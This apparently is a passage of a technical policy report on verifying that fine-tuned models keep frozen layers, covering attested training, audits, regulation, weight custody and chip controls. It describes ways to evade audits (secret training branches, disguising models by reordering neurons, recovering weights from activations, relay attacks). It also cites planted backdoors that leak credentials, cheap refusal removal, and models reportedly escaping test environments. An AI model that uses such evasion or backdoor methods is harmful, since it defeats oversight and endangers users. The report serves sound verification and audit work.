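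Here the model root comes from the model's Merkle tree. Each record includes the previous one, so the provider can't alter an old version without changing every later record. AFTUNE, the recording system from Jin and colleagues, similarly links the groups of steps within a single job.

Links between consecutive versions are enough to verify frozen blocks, because if the lower 24 blocks match between each version and the next, they also match between the first and the last. To check a limit on the size of changes, the auditor should compare every version directly with the released base model, because ten jobs that each stay within a norm limit of ε could together move the weights by 10ε.

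A chain of records can't rule out a secret branch. The provider could copy version 3, train the copy with all 32 blocks unfrozen and publish no record of it. It could also show the auditor one chain and its customers another. To prevent this, the provider could publish the records in a public log that nobody can edit. If the attested serving software loads only models listed in that log, it can't serve the secret branch to customers. The software should also check which version is current, so that the provider can't go back to an older one with a known fault.

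Cankaya gives the example of a stricter rule that governments might agree on, requiring developers to commit every checkpoint and its training data to at least one independent body. This would leave less room for undeclared branches, but the body would still depend on the developer to report each checkpoint.

### Checking individual answers

A provider without TEE-equipped GPUs can use AFTUNE to support its claim about which model it serves. AFTUNE treats each customer request as a single step with only a forward pass. The provider records and hashes activations as it does in training. If the customer later questions an answer, a TEE recomputes the output of one group of layers with the verified model's weights.

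Jin and colleagues summarise the overhead as a delay of 10 percent at best, 1 to 5 MB of storage per request and 5 to 15 seconds for verification. The table shows their measurements for two language models.

| Model | Layers per group | Response time without and with recording | Extra time | Storage per request | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 359 and 409 ms | 14% | 5.87 MB | 7.0 s |
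| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 359 and 392 ms | 9% | 3.16 MB | 9.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 359 and 387 ms | 8% | 1.36 MB | 14.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 341 and 389 ms | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 341 and 372 ms | 9% | 2.09 MB | 8.3 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 341 and 355 ms | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |

The percentages here come from the response times. For Llama, the paper prints 19, 14 and 13 percent, which don't match its own times.

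The storage figures probably come from short requests. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token at each edge, so recording one edge for a 1,000-token exchange would take 16 MB at four bytes per number. A busy service would need far more storage than the table suggests, unless it deleted most records soon after the customer chose what to check.

The checks also require 32-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit format that Jin and colleagues tested, a provider could change an answer by disturbing the activations so slightly that the disturbance looked like a rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the disturbances were clearly distinguishable from them. A provider that normally serves models in 16-bit would have to accept slower answers and use twice the memory for weights, in addition to the overhead of recording.

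Cankaya suggests a way to keep the 16-bit format. If the provider logs the batch size, software versions and other details that affect rounding, an auditor can reproduce the original answer bit for bit, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, but the program that imitates the GPU's rounding is not yet optimised for speed.

The suspected change determines how much of each answer the auditor needs to check. If the provider swapped in a different model, every group of layers would fail, so checking one would be enough. An extra adapter on block 5 would affect only one of the running example's eight groups of four layers, so checking one group at random would find it one time in eight. The auditor should check all eight groups and confirm that the last one leads to the answer the customer received. At 12.5 seconds per group, checking 300 requests this way would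 take a little over eight hours on one TEE. If all 300 passed, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the recorded answers came from an altered model.

Both AFTUNE and attested serving rely on the customer to notice a missing hash or an invalid report, but a customer working with the provider would ignore these. The auditor could send test requests, but the provider might recognise the auditor's account and route its requests to the verified model. It would be safer for the auditor to choose from all customers' requests. To confirm that the provider hasn't left any out, the auditor could use a count from a source outside the provider's control, such as a network tap.

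## Use of the evidence in audits and regulation

An auditor can collect this evidence only if a law, a contract or the provider's own promise gives it access. As of early December 2026, no enacted rule appears to require proof that parameters stayed frozen. A provider would more likely use the proof to support a broader statement it has made to a regulator, such as its description of how it trains models or a promise in its safety plan.

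### Who can demand evidence

| Rule | Who has duties | What it provides for | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents on request, evaluation by the European Commission | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Annual independent audit | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Public registry, standards of independence | 1 January 2029 |
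| White House accord | The six companies that signed | External auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary |

The EU's powers are the only ones a regulator could use today on a model like the one in the running example. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or images. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the required contents, including the FLOP used, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training". A list of frozen parameters could count as a relevant detail, but the provider would only have to describe it.

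As well as reviewing documents, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An evaluation with access to the weights could include hashing them.

So far the Commission has mostly asked providers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned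 of some cases from the press. A regulator that depends on a provider's list of fine-tuning jobs would likewise not know whether the list was complete.

Virkkunen said that formal investigations were also possible. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. It also described a dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during pre-release testing, since the Act generally exempts pre-release research and development. A provider might use the same exemption to keep its internal fine-tuning jobs out of an inquiry.

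The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the duties and fines for general-purpose models already apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

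Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with it. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws it draws on don't require annual audits. Carahsoft, a technology reseller that has summarised the law, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

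Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. But the audit tests the developer against its own framework, so it covers a parameter freeze only if the framework includes one. If the framework states that customers can't change the lower layers, the auditor needs evidence for that statement. A developer that leaves the statement out doesn't have to prove it, which gives developers a reason to make fewer specific promises.

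California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and their report must include a signed statement that they followed the law. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the bill together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 doesn't itself require a company to hire an auditor, and registration wouldn't show that an auditor has the skills to review a training script or rebuild a VM image.

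The White House accord has the least force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method. Google signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell fine-tuning, did not.

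### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a company that changes someone else's model enough becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this. According to its *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. A company above this threshold has a provider's duties, but only for its modification.

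Suppose the developer of the running example's 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The running example's job: 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The threshold is 100,000 times the job's compute. At the speed assumed earlier, the job takes 1.7 hours on one H100, and reaching the threshold would take about 19 years on the same GPU. A company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold if it trained all 32 blocks, or 10 trillion if it froze the lower 24.

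Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute its developer used. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that can't estimate this figure should use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most advanced models) and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The running example would still be about 14,000 times below the lower threshold.

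The threshold doesn't apply to a provider that tunes its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the rule covers only downstream actors, and that fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider in the running example therefore can't argue that a tuned version is a new model outside its existing duties. A customer might count as a downstream actor because it supplied the data, but its job would be too small to cross the threshold.

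Metering is accurate enough for this rule, although it is too imprecise to verify a freeze. The job in the running example would be below the threshold even if its compute estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

However, the compute threshold doesn't measure what a freeze is meant to protect. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, but Lermen and colleagues removed a model's refusals for less than $200, and Lee and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples. A regulator concerned about refusals therefore needs a different way to choose which fine-tuning jobs to examine.

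### What goes in the evidence file

An audit of the running example's service could use a file with five parts.

| Part | What the provider hands over | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Frozen blocks, adapter ban, storage format, permitted settings | Compares it with what the provider told the regulator, and confirms that the measured VM image contains it |
| Commitments | Root hashes of the base model and every finished model, with publication dates and the hashes of the frozen groups | Recomputes the roots and checks that the frozen groups match the base model |
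| Attestation reports | Signed hardware reports and the manifest for each job | Checks signatures, firmware versions and measurements, then matches the manifest to the commitments |
| Job log | Every job and machine, with start and end times | Looks for jobs without manifests and hours without jobs |
| Metering summary | GPU-hours for each job and machine, with the cloud company's bills if there are any | Compares them with the expected compute and selects unusual jobs for recomputation |

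The log and the metering summary are meant to support the completeness claim. The provider would have to add attestation reports from the servers that handle customer requests to support the served-model claim.

The provider has to build this file as it runs jobs, publishing commitments along the way, because a hash published in 2028 doesn't show what a model contained in 2027. Attestation has a similar problem, because an auditor who comes once a year can't send a nonce to each job as it starts. The provider could use a number from a public randomness service instead. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, the hardware must have signed the report after the number was published. If the provider also puts a hash of the manifest in a public log that day, the auditor can date the job to within a day.

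Suppose the service ran 20,000 jobs in a year, each the size of the running example. Software could check every signature and compare every set of hashes, because the hashes for one job take up only a few hundred bytes. Keeping the records for recomputation would be much harder, because at the earlier AFTUNE estimate of about 9 TB per job, a year's records would take up 180,000 TB. A provider whose training is repeatable bit for bit can instead keep only the training files, settings and software versions, and repeat whichever jobs the auditor picks. A training file of 25 million tokens is about 100 MB, so a year's files would take up 2 TB.

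Customers may want the provider to delete their training files soon after the job. The auditor could still check the hashes after deletion, but nobody could rerun the job. The provider needs to agree with customers on how long it will keep the files, and the auditor should choose its sample before that period ends.

The auditor also needs records to compare with the job log, and customer invoices are a good start. Every paid job should have a manifest, and every tuned model available to customers should appear in the log. A secret job for an important customer might appear in payment records even if the engineers left it out of the log. Checking invoices wouldn't find a job that nobody paid for.

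### What people have tested

Researchers have tested ways to audit finished models without seeing their weights, but these audits did not check how the models had been fine-tuned. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running safety benchmarks inside a TEE so that the provider and the auditor don't have to reveal their secrets to each other. Users could then verify that they are talking to a model that passed. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

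In a 2026 trial with a much larger model, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, published on the website of Tinfoil, the company that provided the confidential-computing platform. The auditor supplies the tests, the provider supplies the weights, and both agree on the code that will run. The weights stay inside the TEE, and the auditor receives only the results.

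Pour Demain also used a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies the model's activations as each layer runs. Normally, the serving software records the list of instructions for producing a token and replays it with a single command. The tool can't work during a replay, so the CPU has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link to the GPU. The table shows how much confidential mode slowed each set-up.

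| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Replay off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Replay off, with tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma give the overhead for GLM-5.1 as 33 to 38 percent, but their table shows 33.4 percent. The 38.3 percent figure is for another model, which they don't name. The percentages also leave out the largest slowdown, which came from turning off replay and attaching the tool. With confidential mode off, this made the unnamed model about 3.5 times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest the tool could turn off replay only for the layers it is inspecting.

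The trial shows that one machine with eight GPUs can run a confidential audit of a very large model. It doesn't show that a company would put its secret weights into such a system, because GLM-5.1, like Llama 3.1, is a model that anyone can download.

The same arrangement could support a freezing claim in two ways. The auditor could test the tuned model's behaviour and have the TEE sign the result together with the model's root hash, which would link the test to the training manifest. Or the agreed code could load the base and tuned models, compare their lower 24 blocks and report whether each block matches. This comparison would be far simpler than the benchmarks these researchers have already run in TEEs.

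TRACE, a proposed standard format for this kind of evidence, is at an earlier stage. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record is a hardware-backed statement of which software ran, which policies applied, what class of data was involved and which tools an AI agent used. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TRACE combines existing internet standards. One defines the format of the claims, and another defines the roles of the machine that produces evidence (the training VM in the running example), the party that checks it (the auditor) and the party that relies on the result (the regulator). A draft standard for public logs covers where the provider would register each record.

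A shared format would help an auditor who works with several providers, since the same software could read all their files. But OPAQUE's announcement contains no test results. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the reference software in ten weeks, which doesn't show how many companies use it or whether it works for training. The announcement originally listed the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation, which will govern the standard, later removed all mentions of the coalition. OPAQUE designed TRACE mainly for AI agents. A provider could refer to its freezing policy and job manifest in a TRACE record, but the auditor would still have to check both.

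### Keeping weights and customer data secret

In an audit, the provider wants to protect its weights, the customer its training data and the auditor its test questions. Encryption can protect all of these until they reach the TEE. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that withholds the key to a model's weights until attestation succeeds, and an auditor can protect its tests the same way. Each party should read the agreed code before releasing its keys, because once the TEE has them, that code determines what leaves the TEE.

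The output needs limits too, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose an auditor records 4,096 inputs to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, along with the corresponding outputs. If the inputs form the columns of X and the outputs form the columns of Y, then Y = WX. As long as no input is a linear combination of the others, the auditor can calculate W = YX⁻¹, apart from rounding errors. The recordings would be only 67 MB at two bytes per number. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the TEE. For a comparison of frozen blocks, 24 yes-or-no answers could be enough.

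Details about the files can also be sensitive. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that companies may want to hide even the size of their weights. In the running example, the Merkle tree's 32 leaves reveal the number of blocks, and the policy lists which blocks are frozen. The provider could add dummy leaves and publish only a hash of the policy, then show the policy to the auditor in confidence.

The manifest needs only a hash of the customer's training file, computed with a secret random value so that nobody can use the hash to check guesses about the file's contents. The auditor can have a TEE repeat the training or count harmful examples, so the auditor doesn't have to read any of them. If the count is high, a person may need to look at the examples, so the provider's contracts with customers should specify who may do this and when.

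A TEE protects weights and data only while they are inside it. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference covers only the period when the model is answering requests, and it lists insecure backups of the weights as a risk it doesn't cover. The training files and checkpoints that a provider keeps for auditors are also unprotected outside the TEE, and they are extra copies that someone could steal.

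The Illinois law requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law also exempts certain information from freedom-of-information requests. The public version of a freeze audit could state how many jobs the auditor checked, which machines the evidence covered and which of the four claims it supported, without revealing any hashes or the model's structure.

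## When users run the model on their own hardware

When customers run the model on machines they rent or own, the provider no longer chooses the training code or keeps the records. What it can still prove depends mostly on whether customers receive the weights in readable form.

A provider can publish open weights, which anyone can download, change and run on rented cloud machines or their own. Alternatively, it can send a customer encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that pass remote attestation. The table shows which claims about the freeze in the running example evidence would support in each setting.

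| Claim | Open weights, rented cloud machines | Open weights, user's own machines | Encrypted weights, customer's attested machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | Only if the user shows the finished model | Only if the user shows the finished model | Yes, for every job the approved software runs |
| Declared run | Only if the user chooses attested training | The same, but weaker because the user controls the hardware | Yes, if the approved software includes the training script |
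| Completeness | No | No | Yes, until weights or keys leak |
| Served model | Only if the user chooses attested serving | The same, but weaker | Yes, if the approved software also serves the model |

### What open weights leave visible

If the running example's provider publishes its 16 GB of weights, it can count downloads from its own site, but it can't see what anyone does with the copies. The model's licence could forbid changes to the lower 24 blocks, but the provider would have no way to find out who ignored the ban. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" for open weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

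A cloud company that rents out the GPU knows who paid and how long the GPU ran but, as Heim and colleagues found, it would have to read the customer's code or data to learn the training settings, which include the choice of trainable blocks. When a cloud company runs the training itself, as Google Cloud does for Llama 3.1, it takes the provider's place and could support a freezing claim with the methods described earlier. But a customer who didn't want the freeze could rent a bare machine instead.

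When users own their machines, there isn't even a bill. Ansari notes that cloud records don't extend to on-premises computing.

### Why customer checks and cluster searches miss the job

The running example's job takes 1.7 hours on one H100. Rules for finding risky training look for something much larger.

A 2023 US executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a warning at 1 percent would come after about 42,000 jobs like the running example. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule in November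 2026, but it targets Chinese firms' access to clusters that could train advanced models.

A cloud company could check every customer's identity, even for small orders. That might help investigators after an incident, but a name and a stated purpose don't show which blocks the customer trained. Customers could also try another company if one turned them away.

Searches based on power use have the same problem of scale. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at most, so the running example's job needs about 1.2 kilowatt-hours in total. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre, but not that of a single GPU in an office. An adapter job might even fit on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, since it needs about 17 GB before activations.

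### What a published hash can identify

A provider that publishes weights can at least let people check that they have the original. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard format for signing models so that others can confirm nobody has altered them. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the signature before testing the model's behaviour, since testing cannot establish which model a file contains. They advise users to record a missing signature as an open risk.

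Small changes can do a lot of damage, and behavioural tests may miss them. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The backdoor made the model leak a project's credentials when a trigger appeared. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. In the running example, that would be 1.6 million weights. A user who had the original model's hash could detect either change by comparing hashes.

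This protects users who want the original model. It doesn't help the provider find users who have changed it, because somebody has to obtain the altered copy to compare it. A user who has retrained the lower blocks can keep the weights private and let others see only the model's answers.

Users can also disguise a copy of the original by reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices. This changes the layer's hash but leaves its output the same apart from rounding. A hash mismatch could therefore come from a retrained block, a disguised copy of the original or an unrelated model.

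### Proof that a user volunteers

Open weights make it easier for a willing user to prove that parameters stayed frozen. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the running example's model itself and tells a regulator that the lower 24 blocks are unchanged. The regulator can download the base model and compare its lower blocks directly with the hospital's, without a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof to protect the base weights. The regulator has to take the hospital's blocks from the model that the hospital uses, because the hospital could otherwise send a copy of the public ones.

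The hospital could support the declared-run claim by training in an attested virtual machine (VM), with the same script and signed manifest that a provider would use. Renting the machine would strengthen this evidence, because the hospital would have no physical access to the chip that signs the attestation reports.

OPAQUE, the confidential-computing company behind the TRACE format, similarly argues in promoting its product that holding the weights and controlling the machines doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified. The hospital's evidence also wouldn't support the completeness claim, because the hospital could train another copy of the public weights elsewhere.

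### Releasing the key to approved software

A provider that wants evidence about every job has to keep control of the weights after it ships them. In September 2026, OPAQUE released a specification for doing this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the software allowed to decrypt them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the process. The model's builder (the provider in the running example) signs the manifest, as does a custodian, which operates the key broker, the service that releases keys.

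1. The provider encrypts the weights. It and the custodian sign a manifest with the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence required.
2. The customer copies the encrypted weights to its own machine and starts the approved software in a TEE.
3. The software asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge that it will accept only once.
4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. It obtains an attestation report that covers the challenge, its own measurement and the temporary public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU supplies evidence too.
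5. The broker checks the signatures, certificates, revocation lists and freshness of the evidence, then looks for the measurement in the manifest.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only the environment that produced the report can read it.
7. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory. It has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if it fails to do so, it must stop and wipe the key.

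The temporary key in step 4 prevents a relay attack, in which a customer forwards a genuine report from someone else's approved machine. The customer would receive a model key that only the other machine could decrypt. In step 5, the broker must use a manifest it already trusts. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, a customer could write one that listed altered software as approved and sign it with its own keys.

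NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design for companies that manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Kubernetes starts programs in small groups called pods, and the design runs each pod in its own protected VM. The machine's operating system and administrators stay outside the VM. Software inside the VM requests the model's key from a key broker, which releases it only after attestation succeeds.

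NVIDIA lists several risks that the design doesn't cover, including flaws in the application, insecure network connections and an operator who shuts the job down. Flaws in the application matter most for verifying a freeze, because the application is the training script.

### What has run on real hardware

OPAQUE reports that it ran the WCM key exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. These tests don't show that the exchange would withstand customers attacking their own hardware. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. If outsiders can reproduce this result, an auditor could confirm that the toolkit matches its published source code.

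The tests that anyone can run are simulations. OPAQUE's public example runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, the broker released the key, and when he changed the measurement, the broker withheld it. A set of 91 tests also passed. They cover signatures, key release, behaviour after release and records of models derived from the original. These tests use made-up processor certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, although a fine-tuning job depends on the GPU.

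Siddique calls the tests a self-check and not an independent certification. They can catch a broker that releases a key when it shouldn't, but a provider would still need to test the full exchange on the hardware its customers use.

### What the released software has to enforce

WCM's published example approves software that serves a model, and software that only serves a model has no reason to change its weights. If customers are to fine-tune, the provider also has to approve a training program, such as the script for the attested job described earlier. Here the customer operates the machine and may want the forbidden change, so the software needs further restrictions:

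- It must never output the decrypted base weights or the model key. As Siddique warns, approving a program's measurement doesn't make the program safe, and approved software with an export function can still export.
- It must encrypt checkpoints and finished models so that only approved software can open them. Otherwise the customer could alter a model between training and serving.
- The serving software must load only models with a signed job manifest, and no adapter on the lower 24 blocks.
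- It must limit what customers can record, since enough activations from inside the model would let them calculate its weights.
- It must report every job. To stop the customer from blocking the report, the software could refuse to serve a new model until the provider's log had confirmed receipt.

These restrictions let the provider support the completeness claim without an inventory of the customer's machines. Nobody can train the encrypted weights without the key, so the broker's records cover every environment that could have run a job. The software reports each job run in those environments.

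If the software must renew its permission every hour, the running example's job has to renew at least once, and a network fault could stop it. But if the interval is a week, a customer could disconnect the machine and keep using a model for days after the provider had withdrawn permission. The software also needs a clock that the customer can't set back. The final step, deleting the key, is hard to verify too, because a program can mark a key as deleted while a copy remains in memory.

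### When weights or keys get out

A customer who extracts the decrypted weights effectively has an open-weights model. The provider can refuse to renew permission, but an extracted copy runs without it. A leaked model key gives the same access to anyone who has the encrypted file.

Help Net Security points out that an attacker with a signing key extracted from a chip could request the model key for an environment that doesn't exist, and the signature would still be valid. The broker may therefore not notice the theft. OPAQUE acknowledges published physical attacks of this type and doesn't claim to have solved them.

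The provider could limit the damage from a leaked model key by encrypting each customer's copy with a different key. A stolen key would then open only one customer's file, and the provider could tell whose it was. This doesn't help if the decrypted weights leak, because they are identical for every customer.

Manifests signed before a leak remain good evidence about the jobs they describe. But the claim that the manifests are complete no longer holds after the leak, and the provider may keep making it for months without knowing it is false.

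### Chips that record or restrict work

When a model's weights are open, the provider has no key to withhold, so some researchers have proposed building controls into the chips. Ansari compares three designs for metering computation.

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of small circuits count down an allowance and stop the chip when it runs out | The circuits are exposed across the chip's surface |
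| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
| Existing counters | New logic uses the H100's built-in counts of operations, memory accesses and power | Firmware can reach the counters, which NVIDIA built for debugging |

Ten thousand embedded blocks with 40,000 transistors each would use only 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of those in an H100. But the wider group of on-chip mechanisms has no working prototype, according to research that Ansari cites. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.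 Owners could also keep using chips already sold, which would have no embedded blocks or guarantee processor.

Counting operations also wouldn't show whether a user had frozen the lower blocks, since training all 32 blocks on half the data takes the same 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An allowance too small for that job would interfere with ordinary use too, because the model needs as much computation to process 150 million tokens without any training.

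A guarantee processor could in principle do more, since it would have access to the data as well as the instructions. But to enforce a freeze it would have to recognise the model, and a user could disguise the model by reordering its neurons first. A chip that ran only approved programs would avoid this problem, but someone would have to approve everything its owner wanted to run.

### What existed in late 2026

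The closest thing in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a software service that became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). An open-source program on the customer's servers sends readings to NVIDIA, including GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth, power and temperature. The service also tracks where chips are and checks their firmware. It can't turn a GPU off, and none of these readings shows which weights a job changed.

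NVIDIA announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA had not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the service works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The running example's H100 is a Hopper chip, so its readings would not be cryptographically attested.

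The requirement doesn't cover US neoclouds or companies that keep GPUs for their own use. Owners of smuggled chips would probably not install the software either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

The Chip Security Act, the proposal in Congress closest to becoming law, also concerns location. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act 42–0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

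*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which allowed periodic on-site audits instead of tracking technology and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. An earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and postponed telemetry and performance limits until after a feasibility study, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains. That draft would have exempted a gaming card used to train an adapter.

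One way to track a chip is to time its reply to a signal from a server at a known location. The chip signs the reply with its own key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

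People disagree about whether chip companies could do this for every exported chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

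Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Such a licence would restrict who could use a chip, but a licensed user could still train any block of an open model.

### Costs to privacy and open research

Detailed meter readings can reveal when a company trains models and how much computing it uses. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off performance counters for this reason, so a meter that relied on them would conflict with the protection customers pay for. A separate meter could send a regulator only an encrypted total, but a total would reveal even less than detailed readings about whether parameters were frozen.

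A mechanism for disabling chips remotely would also attract attackers and create distrust between countries. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. To address such concerns, the earlier draft of the Chip Security Act would have banned features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

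Chips that ran only approved programs would burden research most. Lee and colleagues trained models on harmful examples, with and without frozen layers, and found that freezing does little to protect refusals. An approval system designed to prevent harmful fine-tuning would probably block that experiment unless it exempted researchers. New training methods would also cause problems. For example, Kim and colleagues' method rotates the weights, which would fail a check that compared the original matrices, even though the method made models safer.

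### The choice between open and locked weights

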